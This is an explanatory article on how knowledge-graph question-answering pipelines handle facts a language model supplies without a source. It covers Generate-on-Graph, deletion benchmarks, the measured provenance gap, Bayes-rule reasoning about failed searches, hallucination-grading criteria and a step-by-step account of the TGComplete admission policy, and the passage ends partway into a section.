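# When Language-Model Pipelines Should Use or Drop Facts They Cannot Source

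## What is an unsupported model-generated fact, and how does it enter a reasoning pipeline?

A large language model absorbs many facts as it learns to predict text, so it can name the capital of France without looking it up. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge because they are stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The weights carry no usable record of where a fact came from. When a model recalls a birth year, it therefore can't identify the source, and its wording is equally fluent whether the year is right or wrong.

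Many questions need several facts in a row. To answer them, developers put the model inside a pipeline, a program that calls the model repeatedly and passes each result to the next step. Most pipelines also retrieve material from outside the model, such as passages from a document collection, web pages, or entries in a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of the form (head, relation, tail), such as (Paris, capital of, France). Each triple is an edge linking two entities, and a program can answer a question by following these edges. A fact's provenance is the record of which triple, passage or tool result it came from.

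An unsupported fact is a statement that a pipeline uses in its reasoning although no search has found an available source that entails it. A passage entails a claim when the passage alone establishes it. An unsupported fact may still be true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) covers machine-written text in general and separates intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. It notes that extrinsic output is sometimes true and can add useful background. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) similarly distinguishes whether a single fact in a graph is verifiable from whether it is correct. A fact is verifiable if some passage in the available collection entails it. It is correct if it is true, which in the paper's experiments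 means that it belongs to the complete graph.

### A missing time zone

*Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He et al., 2024) provides the standard illustration. A user asks for the time zone of Apple's headquarters. With a complete graph, the pipeline starts at Apple Inc., follows the headquarters edge to Cupertino, and then follows the time zone edge to Pacific Standard Time.

Without the last triple, the graph still holds (Cupertino, located in, California) and (Cupertino, adjoins, Palo Alto), but it has no time zone for Cupertino. The time zone is then a missing edge, a fact that the reasoning needs but the graph does not contain.

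The pipeline can search documents for a sentence about Cupertino's time zone. It can also infer the zone from California's, which the graph may contain, but this assumes that a city shares its state's time zone. That assumption holds in California but is unsafe in Tennessee, which spans two zones. Or the pipeline can ask the model, which will almost certainly answer correctly. If the pipeline uses the model's answer, Pacific Standard Time enters the reasoning as an unsupported fact. Because the answer is also correct, the case is awkward for anyone who wants a simple rule.

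### How Generate-on-Graph fills the gap

Generate-on-Graph (GoG) accepts facts the model generates without requiring a source for them. It was designed in 2024 and newer systems have surpassed it, but it is still the usual point of comparison. GoG alternates between three operations.

In the thinking step, the model breaks the question into parts and decides what to do next. In the searching step, a program queries the graph for every relation attached to the current entity, and the model picks the most relevant. For Apple Inc., the list might contain founder, headquarters and chief executive. If the model picks headquarters, the triple (Apple Inc., headquarters, Cupertino) is added to the context.

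When the search yields no direct answer, the model calls the generating step. A keyword-ranking method first selects related triples from earlier searches, in this case those about California and Palo Alto. The model then writes new triples from these and from its own memory, repeating the process several times to reduce chance errors. It reviews its output and keeps the triples it rates most likely to be accurate. These join the context in the same format as triples from the graph, so only the preceding "generate" action in the log shows that the model wrote them.

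The review consults no source. Its prompt tells the model to select relevant triples "based on your inherent knowledge", so the model checks each triple against the same memory that produced it. Repetition can catch a random error, but it does little against one that the model makes every time. One of the failures that Xu and colleagues report appears to be of this kind. When asked for the mascot of Syracuse University's sports teams, GoG found nothing in the graph, generated "Orangemen", kept it, and gave it as the answer. The mascot is Otto the Orange; Orangemen is a name for the team.

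The generating step can also supply an unsupported fact when the graph contains a source that the search overlooked. In another published example, GoG needed the Canadian province that contains Montreal. The graph had the fact, but the model followed the wrong relation and supplied Quebec from memory. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the rate of generate operations on one set of questions was 21.0% with the full graph and 35.9% after heavy deletion.

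### The deletion benchmark and its scores

Xu and colleagues also built the test that later systems of this kind reuse. It uses two question sets over Freebase, a public knowledge graph that Google closed in 2016. WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) has mostly one-step questions, and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has harder, multi-step ones. Each question comes with a formal query that produces its answer. To delete facts, they run this query on the full graph, list the triples on the path to the answer, and remove each with a fixed probability of 20, 40, 60 or 80%. When they remove a triple, they also remove every other relation between the same two entities. At the 40% level, the average question lost 4.3 edges in CWQ and 13.9 in WebQSP.

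Because the experimenters know which triples they deleted, they can check the facts a model fills in. Kang and colleagues later used the deleted triples to grade individual filled-in facts as well as final answers.

The scores below are Hits@1, the percentage of questions whose top answer is right. Think-on-Graph is an earlier system that only follows existing edges. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) tests a newer system of the same name with more recent models, and is the source of the GPT-5.5 rows. In those rows, the "no graph" figure is the model's score when it reasons alone.

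| System and model | CWQ: no graph | CWQ: complete | CWQ: 40% deleted | WebQSP: no graph | WebQSP: complete | WebQSP: 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoG, GPT-3.5 | 38.8 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 62.6 | 78.7 | 66.6 |
| GoG, GPT-4 | 55.6 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 84.4 | 80.3 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| Explore-over-Graph, GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 83.8 |

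Deleting triples from the graph lowers GoG's score on CWQ most of the way to what it gets with no graph. In Xu et al.'s test of the open model Qwen-1.5 on CWQ with 40% deletion, turning off the step that generates new triples lowered the score from 50.6 to 48.6, so admitting unsourced facts had added only two points. By 2026, GPT-5.5, answering from memory alone, matched Think-on-Graph on the depleted CWQ graph.

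These scores can rank systems that the same team ran on the same files, but they mean little as absolute levels. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples by hand and judged only 52% of WebQSP examples and 49.3% of CWQ examples factually correct. Some reference answers are out of date. For example, one question asks for the current president of Peru and expects Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, so a model that answers from memory with a later president is marked wrong. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that random deletion can leave a question with no route to its answer, and that several published systems report "Hits@1" while their code only checks whether the right answer occurs somewhere in the output.

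Real gaps also differ from random ones. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed 30% of the supporting edges from questions in a newer benchmark and varied which ones it removed. GoG lost 12.1 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall, when the edges were chosen at random, and 19.8 points when they were next to the answer, as Cupertino's time zone is. *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) added 200 new questions about facts that Freebase lacks or holds in outdated form. Generated triples gave GoG no advantage over plain recall on these questions. With the model DeepSeek-v3, GoG scored 49.5%, slightly below the 51.0% that the same model scored when reasoning step by step with no graph.

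### Other points of entry

GoG draws on the model's memory through a named action. Other pipelines let in unsupported facts less visibly. In the retrieval system that Liu and colleagues propose, one agent searches the graph, another searches Wikipedia, and a third weighs their answers. But if the graph agent cannot find the entity or runs out of steps, it answers from memory, and the Wikipedia agent does the same when its passages are insufficient. The answer to one sub-question then becomes the starting point for the next. A misremembered name at the first step would therefore send the second step to the wrong articles, even though everything retrieved there would have a genuine source.

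Unsupported facts can also enter through database software. *GenSPARQL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs, with an operator that gets values missing from the graph from a language model. Its test graph of the 2026 football World Cup lists 1,248 players without their positions. Three small open models gave the right position for 55 to 59% of players, compared with 33% for answering "midfielder" every time. They gave the right birth year for 69 to 90% of Nobel laureates. Users can filter on these values, for example by requesting all defenders in Group A. A defender whose position the model got wrong would then be missing from the results, with no sign of the omission.

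El Khatib and Difallah fill gaps without relying on the model's memory. Their system learns statistical patterns from the remaining triples, uses them to rank likely tails for a missing edge, and lets the language model choose among the candidates. They describe this recovery as grounded in the graph, and it beats GoG on three of the four depleted and complete settings they compare with GPT-4. An edge predicted this way is still unsupported in the sense defined above, because other triples make it plausible but do not entail it.

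### No source, or a source of unknown standing

Provenance uncertainty covers two situations. In the first, the pipeline finds no source for a fact. For example, it searches for Cupertino's time zone and no passage states it. The collection may be too small, the search may have been poor, or it may be that nobody has ever written the fact down in a single readable sentence.

Alternatively, the pipeline finds a passage that plainly states the fact but cannot determine how reliable the passage is. Suppose four web pages give Cupertino's time zone in identical words. They may be four independent sources or one page and three copies, and the author of the original may be unknown. More searching helps when the pipeline has no source, but in this case it may only find more copies.

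Automated checks handle this second problem crudely. Kang and colleagues built TGComplete, a policy that admits a fact only after checking it against retrieved text. Part of its score rewards agreement among "independent" sources, measured by counting the distinct Wikipedia articles in which both entities appear together. The program does not check for near-duplicates or mirrored content, and Kang and colleagues warn that "independent" has no stricter statistical meaning here.

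### Admit, abstain or label

An admission policy is the rule for whether later reasoning steps may use a candidate fact. If the pipeline admits the triple giving Cupertino's time zone, the walk continues to Pacific Standard Time as if the graph had supplied that triple. If the pipeline abstains, it leaves the triple out and looks for another route. It can also admit the triple with a label that marks it as recalled from memory, and carry that label through to the answer.

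Abstaining on a single fact is different from declining to answer, which means withholding the whole reply. A pipeline that abstains on Cupertino's time zone may still reach the answer through California, or the model may supply it from memory in its final step, where rules about edges don't apply. A pipeline can also override a refusal. In GoG, when the model outputs "unknown" as its final answer, the program searches one step further in the graph instead of returning that answer to the user.

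Judging a policy takes several measures, which differ in the following invented example. Suppose a set of questions needs ten missing facts, and a pipeline admits four facts, three of them correct and among the ten needed. Edge precision, the share of admitted facts that are correct, is 75%. Edge recall, the share of needed correct facts that the pipeline admits, is 30%. If a judge model, a separate language model that compares claims with passages, classifies only one of the four facts as entailed by its source, strict faithfulness is 25%. Suppose the available sources entail only that one of the three correct facts. The provenance gap, the share of correct facts that those sources cannot verify, is then two thirds.

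Coverage and selective risk are the usual measures for decisions to commit or hold back, whether on single facts or whole answers. A system that answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 8 of those 80 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%. Auditability means that a third party can trace each step of an answer to its source and check it. In the invented case, an auditor could do that for only one of the four admitted facts, although three are true.

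## If no source can be found for a fact, is it probably false?

The lack of a source is usually not enough to conclude that a fact is probably false. A failed search counts against a fact only if the search would probably have found a source had the fact been true, and for many true facts it would not have. A fact can be correct or incorrect, and either verifiable or unverifiable, which gives four combinations.

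| | Some available passage entails it | No available passage entails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Paris is the capital of France, in a collection with an article on Paris | Cupertino keeps Pacific time, in a collection where no article mentions it |
| **Incorrect** | Ollanta Humala is the president of Peru, in a collection with an old article on Peru | Cupertino keeps Eastern time |

Checking a fact against sources shows whether a source can be found, but the person asking the question usually cares whether the fact is true. The provenance gap is the share of true facts for which the check finds no source.

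The right-hand column combines missing support with contradiction, but *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) separates them. It gives a claim one of four statuses: supported, contradicted, unsupported, or out of schema, which means that the graph's vocabulary cannot express it. An article that put Cupertino on Eastern time would be evidence against Pacific time, while one that leaves out the time zone may be no evidence.

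### Measuring the gap

In June 2026 Kang and colleagues used the deletion benchmark to measure the gap. They drew 300 questions from each of four test sets (CWQ and WebQSP, each with 20% or 40% deletion). Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used the full text of the Wikipedia articles on 6,040 entities, about 16 million words. They chose entities that were the topics of the questions or lay on the reasoning paths, so the collection suited the questions unusually well.

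A fact that a pipeline filled in counted as correct if it matched a deleted triple or one still in the graph. It counted as supported if a model other than the one that produced it judged that a passage strictly entailed it. With ordinary retrieval, 86 to 96% of the correct facts had no supporting passage.

A poor search could have produced that result, so Kang and colleagues repeated it with exhaustive retrieval. For each correct fact, a program searched all 6,040 articles, not just the top few that the retriever returned, for text that named both the head and the tail. The two names could be anywhere in the same article, whereas ordinary retrieval required them to be within 50 words of each other. The judge then read every match and decided whether the text established the fact. This found support for only 4 to 14% of the correct facts that had lacked it. The table gives the share of correct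 facts that still had no support.

| Test set | Facts filled in by GoG | Facts filled in by TGComplete |
|---|---|---|
| CWQ, 20% deleted | 89.8% | 75.9% |
| CWQ, 40% deleted | 96.4% | 86.1% |
| WebQSP, 20% deleted | 93.9% | 86.4% |
| WebQSP, 40% deleted | 94.4% | 92.4% |

This is where the headline range of 76 to 96% comes from. The gap is smaller for TGComplete in every row, presumably because it takes its candidates from retrieved passages, whereas GoG takes them from the model's memory. The TGComplete figures are still oddly high, given that a program found these candidates in a text, but for most of the correct ones the judge found no text that entailed them. Some of the gap must therefore depend on how strictly the judge assesses entailment.

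### Why true facts leave no passage behind

This is partly because of how databases store facts. Freebase often represents an event by an unnamed node. A marriage, for example, can have a node linked to both spouses and the date. No encyclopedia sentence will name that node, since it has only an identifier. For structural relations of this kind, Kang and colleagues found a gap of 94 to 100%. The fact may still be in print, because an article can say who married whom without matching the triple.

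Other facts are spread across more than one passage. One article might place Cupertino in Santa Clara County, and another might give the county's time zone. A reader can infer Cupertino's time zone from the two together, but neither passage entails it alone.

Rare entities are a third cause, since little text exists about them, and their gap was 81 to 93%. But rarity can't be the main cause, because commonsense relations had a gap of 88 to 92%. Writers tend to leave out what every reader already knows. (These breakdowns by type seem to come from the ordinary search. Kang and colleagues list a breakdown under exhaustive retrieval as future work.)

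The wider search mostly produced false matches. For the correct triple (English, spoken in, Cyprus), the program found "English" and "Cyprus" together only because a text mentioned James II of Cyprus, a fifteenth-century king. A checker that only required both terms to appear together would have recorded that text as a source, even though it contained nothing about language.

### What a failed search does to the odds

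Bayes' rule shows how far a failed search should move a belief. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds that the fact is correct, after the search = odds before × P(no support | correct) ÷ P(no support | incorrect)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the search has taught nothing.

Kang and colleagues report how often correct and incorrect facts had support in one setting, GoG on CWQ with 40% deletion, using the ordinary search. The search found support for 4% of the correct facts and 4% of the incorrect ones. That left 96% of each group without support, so the ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.96 = 1. Suppose a pipeline proposes 1,000 facts and 200 of them are correct. The search would find no support for 192 correct facts and 768 incorrect ones, so 20% of the unsupported facts (192 of 960) would be correct, the same share as before the search. The share would also be 20% among the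 supported facts (8 of 40).

That equality comes from a single setting, but a weaker conclusion does not depend on it. The probability that an incorrect fact lacks support cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot be lower than the provenance gap. In the best case, the search never finds a source for an incorrect fact. Even then, at the smallest gap in the table (about 76%), 152 of the 200 correct facts would lack support, along with all 800 incorrect ones. Failing to find a source would therefore lower the chance that a fact is correct from 20% to 16%. Every supported fact would be correct in this case, so finding a source could be much stronger evidence than failing to find one.

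An unsupported fact in these experiments may well be false, because most of GoG's guesses were poor before anyone searched for a source. Only 3 to 14% of the facts it admitted matched a deleted triple. A strong model that names Cupertino's time zone is much more likely to be right, and a failed search in a collection like this one should barely change that likelihood.

### Is support at least a weak sign of truth?

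Kang and colleagues think so, describing verifiability as a noisy but positive signal of correctness. They cite the higher edge precision of the facts admitted by TGComplete, which checks for source support, compared with those admitted by GoG. But the two systems follow different reasoning routes and propose different candidates. TGComplete's precision could be higher because its check removes false facts, or because candidates taken from Wikipedia are already better. In a control run, the researchers put GoG's candidates through TGComplete's check, but they reported source support and final answers, not how many of the surviving facts were correct.

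A cleaner test is to hold the candidates fixed and check whether the correct ones have support more often. The 4% to 96% comparison does this and shows no difference. But only about 20 of the 507 facts GoG admitted in that setting (4%) had support, so chance could easily hide even a twofold difference.

TGComplete's own decisions look worse for the claim, because the facts it rejected appear to have been correct more often than those it admitted. On CWQ with 40% deletion, 15.2% of admitted facts were correct, compared with 24.4% of rejected facts. On WebQSP the figures were 21.4% and 50.2%. These percentages may not be comparable, because the figure for admitted facts counts only exact matches with deleted triples, while the figure for rejected facts may also count triples that were still in the graph. A weak positive signal is plausible, and evidence from other settings below favours it,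 but these experiments do not establish it.

### How much depends on the collection

Kang and colleagues state the main limits of their measurement. They accepted only single passages as support, so a fact that could be inferred only by combining two articles counted as unverifiable. They searched one Wikipedia-based collection rather than the wider web, and they left out tables and infoboxes. Infoboxes, the summary boxes at the top of many articles, often hold the kind of fact a database stores. A search by name can also miss a fact when the source words it differently, such as "Pacific Time Zone" for "Pacific Standard Time".

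Kang and colleagues also tried the 200 newer questions that Liu and colleagues wrote, where the gap was 87.5% for GoG and 83.3% for TGComplete. These questions come without deleted triples, so Kang and colleagues had to judge correctness indirectly, from the answer entity. They also had few facts to judge. They claim only that the result points in the same direction.

Several projects have had a model write out facts from memory, as triples or encyclopedia articles, and then checked a sample against broader evidence. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) compared 1,000 triples with five search-result snippets each. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) used web search to check triples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini write about a million articles and checked claims from them against Wikipedia. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge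 Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports a check by human judges who could search the web for evidence.

| Check | Evidence | Supported | Undecided | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* | Five search snippets | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| *GPTKB v1.5* | Web search | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| Saeed and Razniewski | Wikipedia article on the subject | 68.4% | 30.5% | 1.2% |
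| *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* | Open web, human judges | 94.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The rows differ in model, kind of fact and judge, so we can't attribute all of the rise from 31% to 94.5% to the collection. Still, the last row is hard to reconcile with the idea that most true facts are unverifiable in general. Results from checking Freebase triples against 6,040 articles may not apply to readable statements checked against the whole web.

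A failed search is also stronger evidence that a fact is false when the search is more thorough, because a thorough search misses fewer true facts. With five snippets, 69% of the triples lacked support, and the judge called about one in ten of those false. With the open web, only 5.5% lacked support, and more than a third of those were false.

In the Wikipedia check, 30.5% of claims were unverifiable, and Saeed and Razniewski do not say how many of these are true. If the judge's other verdicts are right, between 68.4% and 98.9% of all the claims checked are true. The unverifiable share also varied between samples, and was only 6.0% in a trial of 500 articles with the same model and settings.

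Sometimes the judge misses support because it can't tell what the fact is about. The knowledge base behind the last row of the table attaches a short description to each entity, to distinguish people and places that share a name. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) reports that when the judge saw the same triples without the subject's description, the share it rated true fell from above 90% to 80%. Facts are harder to verify if a pipeline records only "James II" and not which James II.

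### When silence does count against a fact

Some sources are complete, so a claim that should appear in them but doesn't is false. For example, a physicist who is not on the official list of Nobel laureates did not win the prize. A correct fact would almost never be missing from that list, so the likelihood ratio is close to zero.

In database research, the closed-world assumption treats a statement missing from the record as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) gives a test for choosing between them for each question. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence covers. When the evidence contains no support, a "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that everything the question asks about falls within what the evidence covers.

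In their example, a program has to determine whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a title containing the phrase "calibrated retrieval". It is given a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. Even with the same titles, the answer depends on what the list covers. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. The answer is also unknown if the list is the complete index of only the main track, since the paper could have appeared in another track.

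Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of test items on this pattern. The items in each pair have the same question and listed facts and differ only in coverage. Models from three families often recognised a complete source even when the wording only implied completeness, but they also tended to treat a partial source as if it covered the question. Prompting mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. A model that reviews its own failed search is therefore likely to treat the failure as stronger evidence than it is.

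Kang and colleagues' Wikipedia collection is a partial source in this sense, as are most collections that a pipeline searches, including the web. A failed search in such a collection supports the verdict "unknown", and the fact remains about as likely to be true as it was before the search, unless there is good reason to think that a true fact of that kind would have appeared there.

### Right answers from insufficient passages

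The same question arises for whole answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of retrieved passages as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Unlike checking for entailment, rating sufficiency doesn't require a proposed answer. Passages can be sufficient even if the answer they give is wrong. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the passages and agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

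The leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions for which the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of this, but they list other ways a model can reach a correct answer. It has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, and it can guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous one. Often the passages contain some of the facts needed and the model supplies the rest. For example, one question is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses, but the model has to remember the role.

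Their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o allow a second calculation with Bayes' rule. A response counts as wrong if it is incorrect or if the model declined to answer.

| Question set | Share with insufficient passages | Right when sufficient | Right when insufficient | Likelihood ratio for "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique (multi-step questions) | 55.4% | 83.4% | 61.4% | about 0.64 |
| FreshQA (questions on changing facts) | 22.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | about 0.21 |

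On Musique, missing support lowers the odds that an answer is correct by about a third, but the answer is still more likely right than wrong. On FreshQA, it cuts the odds to about a fifth. FreshQA comes with web pages that people picked because they should contain the answer, so failing to find it there is stronger evidence that the answer is wrong. Its questions also concern recent events, which a model is less likely to have learned. In both datasets, supported answers are more likely to be correct. This is the positive signal that Kang and colleagues were looking for, but for whole answers rather than single facts.

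The prior odds also matter here. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, was right on only 10.1% of the Musique questions with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues designed the 115 human-labelled cases to be difficult, and five models were right on only 8 to 23% of those with insufficient passages. Much of the shortfall came from refusals. GPT-4o declined to answer 61.5% of these questions and was right on about 60% of those it did answer.

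### When graders count unsupported claims as errors

Confusing verifiability with correctness also distorts the measurement of errors. Many tests of hallucination detectors work by comparing a model's answer with a short reference answer, such as "Paris". Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, a study from the University of Helsinki, point out that a grader can apply two different criteria. For an answer *a* and a set of reference answers *R*, where ⊨ means "entails" and a value of 1 marks a hallucination, the criteria are:

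y_faith(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains any claim *c* such that *R* ⊭ *c*

y_fact(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains any claim *c* such that *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is a specific factual claim and is false

Reference faithfulness penalises anything that the reference does not establish, while factual correctness penalises only contradictions and false details. Suppose the question is what the capital of France is. Both criteria reject "Lyon", and both reject "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false. If an answer correctly adds the river on which Paris stands, but the reference does not mention it, the addition is a hallucination under reference faithfulness and acceptable under factual correctness.

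To see how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues put 300 questions from three public sets to three small open models and collected 900 answers. A human annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, looking facts up where the reference was not enough, and accepted 499 and rejected 401. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3%. Seven judge models then graded all 900 answers twice, first with a prompt that defined hallucination as lack of support and then with one that defined it as factual error. The table shows the results for three of the judges, summed over the three answering models.

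| Judge model | Accepted answers flagged, faithfulness prompt | Accepted answers flagged, factual prompt | Rejected answers missed, faithfulness prompt | Rejected answers missed, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 (76%) | 76 (15%) | 4 (1%) | 47 (12%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 (51%) | 58 (12%) | 15 (4%) | 66 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 (17%) | 54 (11%) | 43 (11%) | 58 (14%) |

When told to look for unsupported claims, GPT-5.4 flagged three quarters of the answers that the annotator had accepted. It was following its instructions, and these flags count as errors only because the annotator used the other criterion. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed much less between the prompts, so two strong judges can apply the same instruction very differently. An older entailment model, which can only test whether the reference establishes the answer, flagged 468 of the 499 answers.

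The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, which might have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini by writing a short and a structured prompt for each criterion. They measured agreement with the annotator on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the criterion raised agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 with the short prompts and from 0.31 to 0.74 with the structured ones. Adding structure to the factual prompt raised agreement by only 0.03.

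To isolate the effect of true additions, the researchers also took 138 answers that both annotators had accepted and cut each down to its core, deleting words but changing none. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Removing the extra material eliminated more than half of the false alarms, but something other than elaboration must account for the rest.

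These rates come from tests with short references and small answering models, and would be different for a pipeline that checks claims against long documents. All three judges in the table also missed more of the rejected answers when they used the factual criterion. This is probably because judging faithfulness only requires reading the reference, while judging factuality requires checking whether "founded in 1887" is true, and the judge may have no source for that either.

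## How does an admission policy decide, step by step?

A failed search rarely shows whether a fact is true, but the pipeline must still use the fact or leave it out. TGComplete, the policy from Kang and colleagues, decides by a rule simple enough to work through by hand. It runs inside an agent that, like Think-on-Graph, walks a graph one edge at a time. The policy applies when the agent is at an entity *h*, needs the value of a relation *r*, and finds no triple of the form (*h*, *r*, ?). In the earlier example, *h* is Cupertino and *r* is the time-zone relation.

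### Finding a candidate

The program builds a query from *h* and *r* and runs two kinds of search, one that matches words and one that matches meaning. It keeps the top five passages. If the local collection has nothing on the entity, the program looks it up on live Wikipedia.

The language model then reads each passage and picks out any entity that could fill the gap. The program ranks these entities by how many different articles they appear in, keeps only the top one as the candidate tail *t*, and records the passages it came from. Suppose two articles yield "Pacific Standard Time" and a third, about a product launch in Cupertino that people watched from New York, yields "Eastern Standard Time". The program keeps Pacific time and discards Eastern time before testing either.

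The model may overlook an answer in a passage, and the policy then rejects a fact it could have supported. The model may also pick a similar but wrong answer, such as Pacific Daylight Time, which the later entailment test has to reject.

### Testing for conflict with the graph

The program immediately rejects any candidate that contradicts the graph, however good its other evidence. To detect contradictions, it uses a hand-made list of 15 relations that should have only one value, such as date of birth and capital, plus ten keywords that catch relations with similar names. A candidate contradicts the graph if *r* is on the list and the triples the agent has gathered already give *h* a different value.

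Candidates probably rarely fail this test, because the graph by definition has no value for a missing edge and so usually contains nothing for the candidate to contradict. The test could still help if the agent had already gathered the right triple but failed to use it.

It also has no rules about types, so it would let "Palo Alto" through as Cupertino's time zone. It doesn't check inverse relations either. If the graph records Anna as Ben's parent, the test doesn't stop a candidate that lists Ben as Anna's parent. It can also reject true facts, because the list includes "spouse". If the graph names one of Elizabeth Taylor's seven husbands, the test rules out the other six.

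### Scoring the evidence

If there is no conflict, the program computes two scores between 0 and 1. For the agreement score, it counts the distinct Wikipedia articles that have a passage naming both *h* and *t*. It divides this count, n_sup, by a constant n_0 and caps the result at 1:

s_multi = min(1, n_sup ÷ n_0)

For the entailment score, the model reads the recorded passages and judges whether they establish the triple:

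s_llm = 1.0 for "entailed", 0.6 for "uncertain", 0 for "not entailed"

The combined score is a weighted sum:

s_final = 0.35 × s_multi + 0.65 × s_llm

The policy admits the candidate if s_final is at least 0.5. The agreement score adds at most 0.35, so the three verdicts lead to different outcomes.

| Model's verdict | Contribution from entailment | Possible total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 0.65 | 0.65 to 1.00 | Always admit |
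| Uncertain | 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.74 | Admit if the agreement score is at least about 0.31 |
| Not entailed | 0 | 0 to 0.35 | Always reject |

The figure of 0.31 comes from solving 0.39 + 0.35 × s_multi ≥ 0.5, which gives s_multi ≥ 0.11 ÷ 0.35. So the model's verdict alone determines whether a fact is admitted, unless the verdict is "uncertain", in which case the number of articles also matters.

How many articles an uncertain candidate needs depends on n_0, for which Kang and colleagues give no value. Suppose a single article mentions both Cupertino and Pacific Standard Time in a sentence about a company's office hours, and the model is uncertain whether this establishes the city's time zone. If n_0 is 3, the agreement score is 0.33, the total is about 0.51, and the policy admits the fact. If n_0 is 4, the total is about 0.48 and the policy rejects it. With any n_0 of 3 or less, one article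 is enough to admit an uncertain candidate, without agreement from another source.

The article count is also a poor measure of agreement, because an article that names both entities counts even if it denies the fact. The program already used this count to pick the candidate, so the agreement score partly reflects how the candidate was selected.

The decision therefore depends mostly on the entailment verdict. The model that runs the agent also gives this verdict, and its prompt does not tell it to ignore facts it learned in training. A model that learned Cupertino's time zone in training may label a vague passage "entailed". An auditor who follows the log would then find a passage that doesn't establish the fact. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, so they used a different model to judge support in their measurements.

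### Retrying without lowering the bar

After a rejection, the program searches again with a more targeted query and repeats the procedure. By default it can do this twice, for three attempts in all. The threshold stays at 0.5 throughout.

If the threshold fell to 0.35 on the last attempt, every uncertain candidate would pass without any agreement, and even one that the model had judged "not entailed" could pass if enough articles mentioned both names. The policy would be most lenient with the facts for which the pipeline had found the least evidence. With a fixed threshold, a retry can succeed only by finding a better passage or candidate.

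Kang and colleagues say this guarantees a lower bound on quality. But the bound applies to the score, and a false fact can still score well. Each retry gives the pipeline another chance to admit one. If every attempt produced a false candidate with an independent 5% chance of passing, three attempts would raise the chance of admitting a false fact from 5% to about 14%. Real attempts often return some of the same passages, so the increase may be smaller.

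If the last attempt fails, TGComplete leaves the edge missing rather than filling it from the model's memory, and the agent carries on with the rest of the graph. If an attempt succeeds, the triple enters the reasoning with the identifiers of its source passages, so an auditor can look them up. TGComplete averaged 5.82 model calls per question and took about 1.6 times as long as GoG.

### How much the settings matter

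Kang and colleagues chose the weights, the threshold and the value of 0.6 for "uncertain" by judgment, without tuning them on data. Afterwards they tried ten combinations of settings. The number of admitted facts and strict faithfulness changed little near the defaults, while thresholds of 0.6 and above admitted fewer facts. No combination beat the defaults on both accuracy and provenance.

Some of that stability follows from the formula. Moving the threshold between 0.39 and 0.65 changes only how much agreement an uncertain verdict needs. At 0.6, for example, the agreement score must be at least 0.6. Above 0.65, an "entailed" verdict no longer passes by itself, and above 0.74 an uncertain one can't pass at all. With the other defaults in place, raising the score for "uncertain" from 0.6 to 0.77 would admit every uncertain candidate, and lowering it to 0.23 would reject them all. The ten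 trials show that the defaults are not fragile, but the settings don't account for how much harm a wrong fact does compared with a missing one.

The researchers also removed parts of the check one at a time, on 150 questions. No removal significantly changed the accuracy of the final answers, though removing the entailment judgment came close to doing so on WebQSP (p = 0.052). They conclude that the parts contribute about equally to accuracy, but the parts can't have equal influence on which facts are admitted, since the agreement score matters only when the verdict is "uncertain". Final answers are also a weak test of that influence, because few of them depend on an unsupported filled-in fact.

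### Three other designs

TGComplete checks one fact at a time against text. Other systems use a different kind of support or apply the check at a different point.

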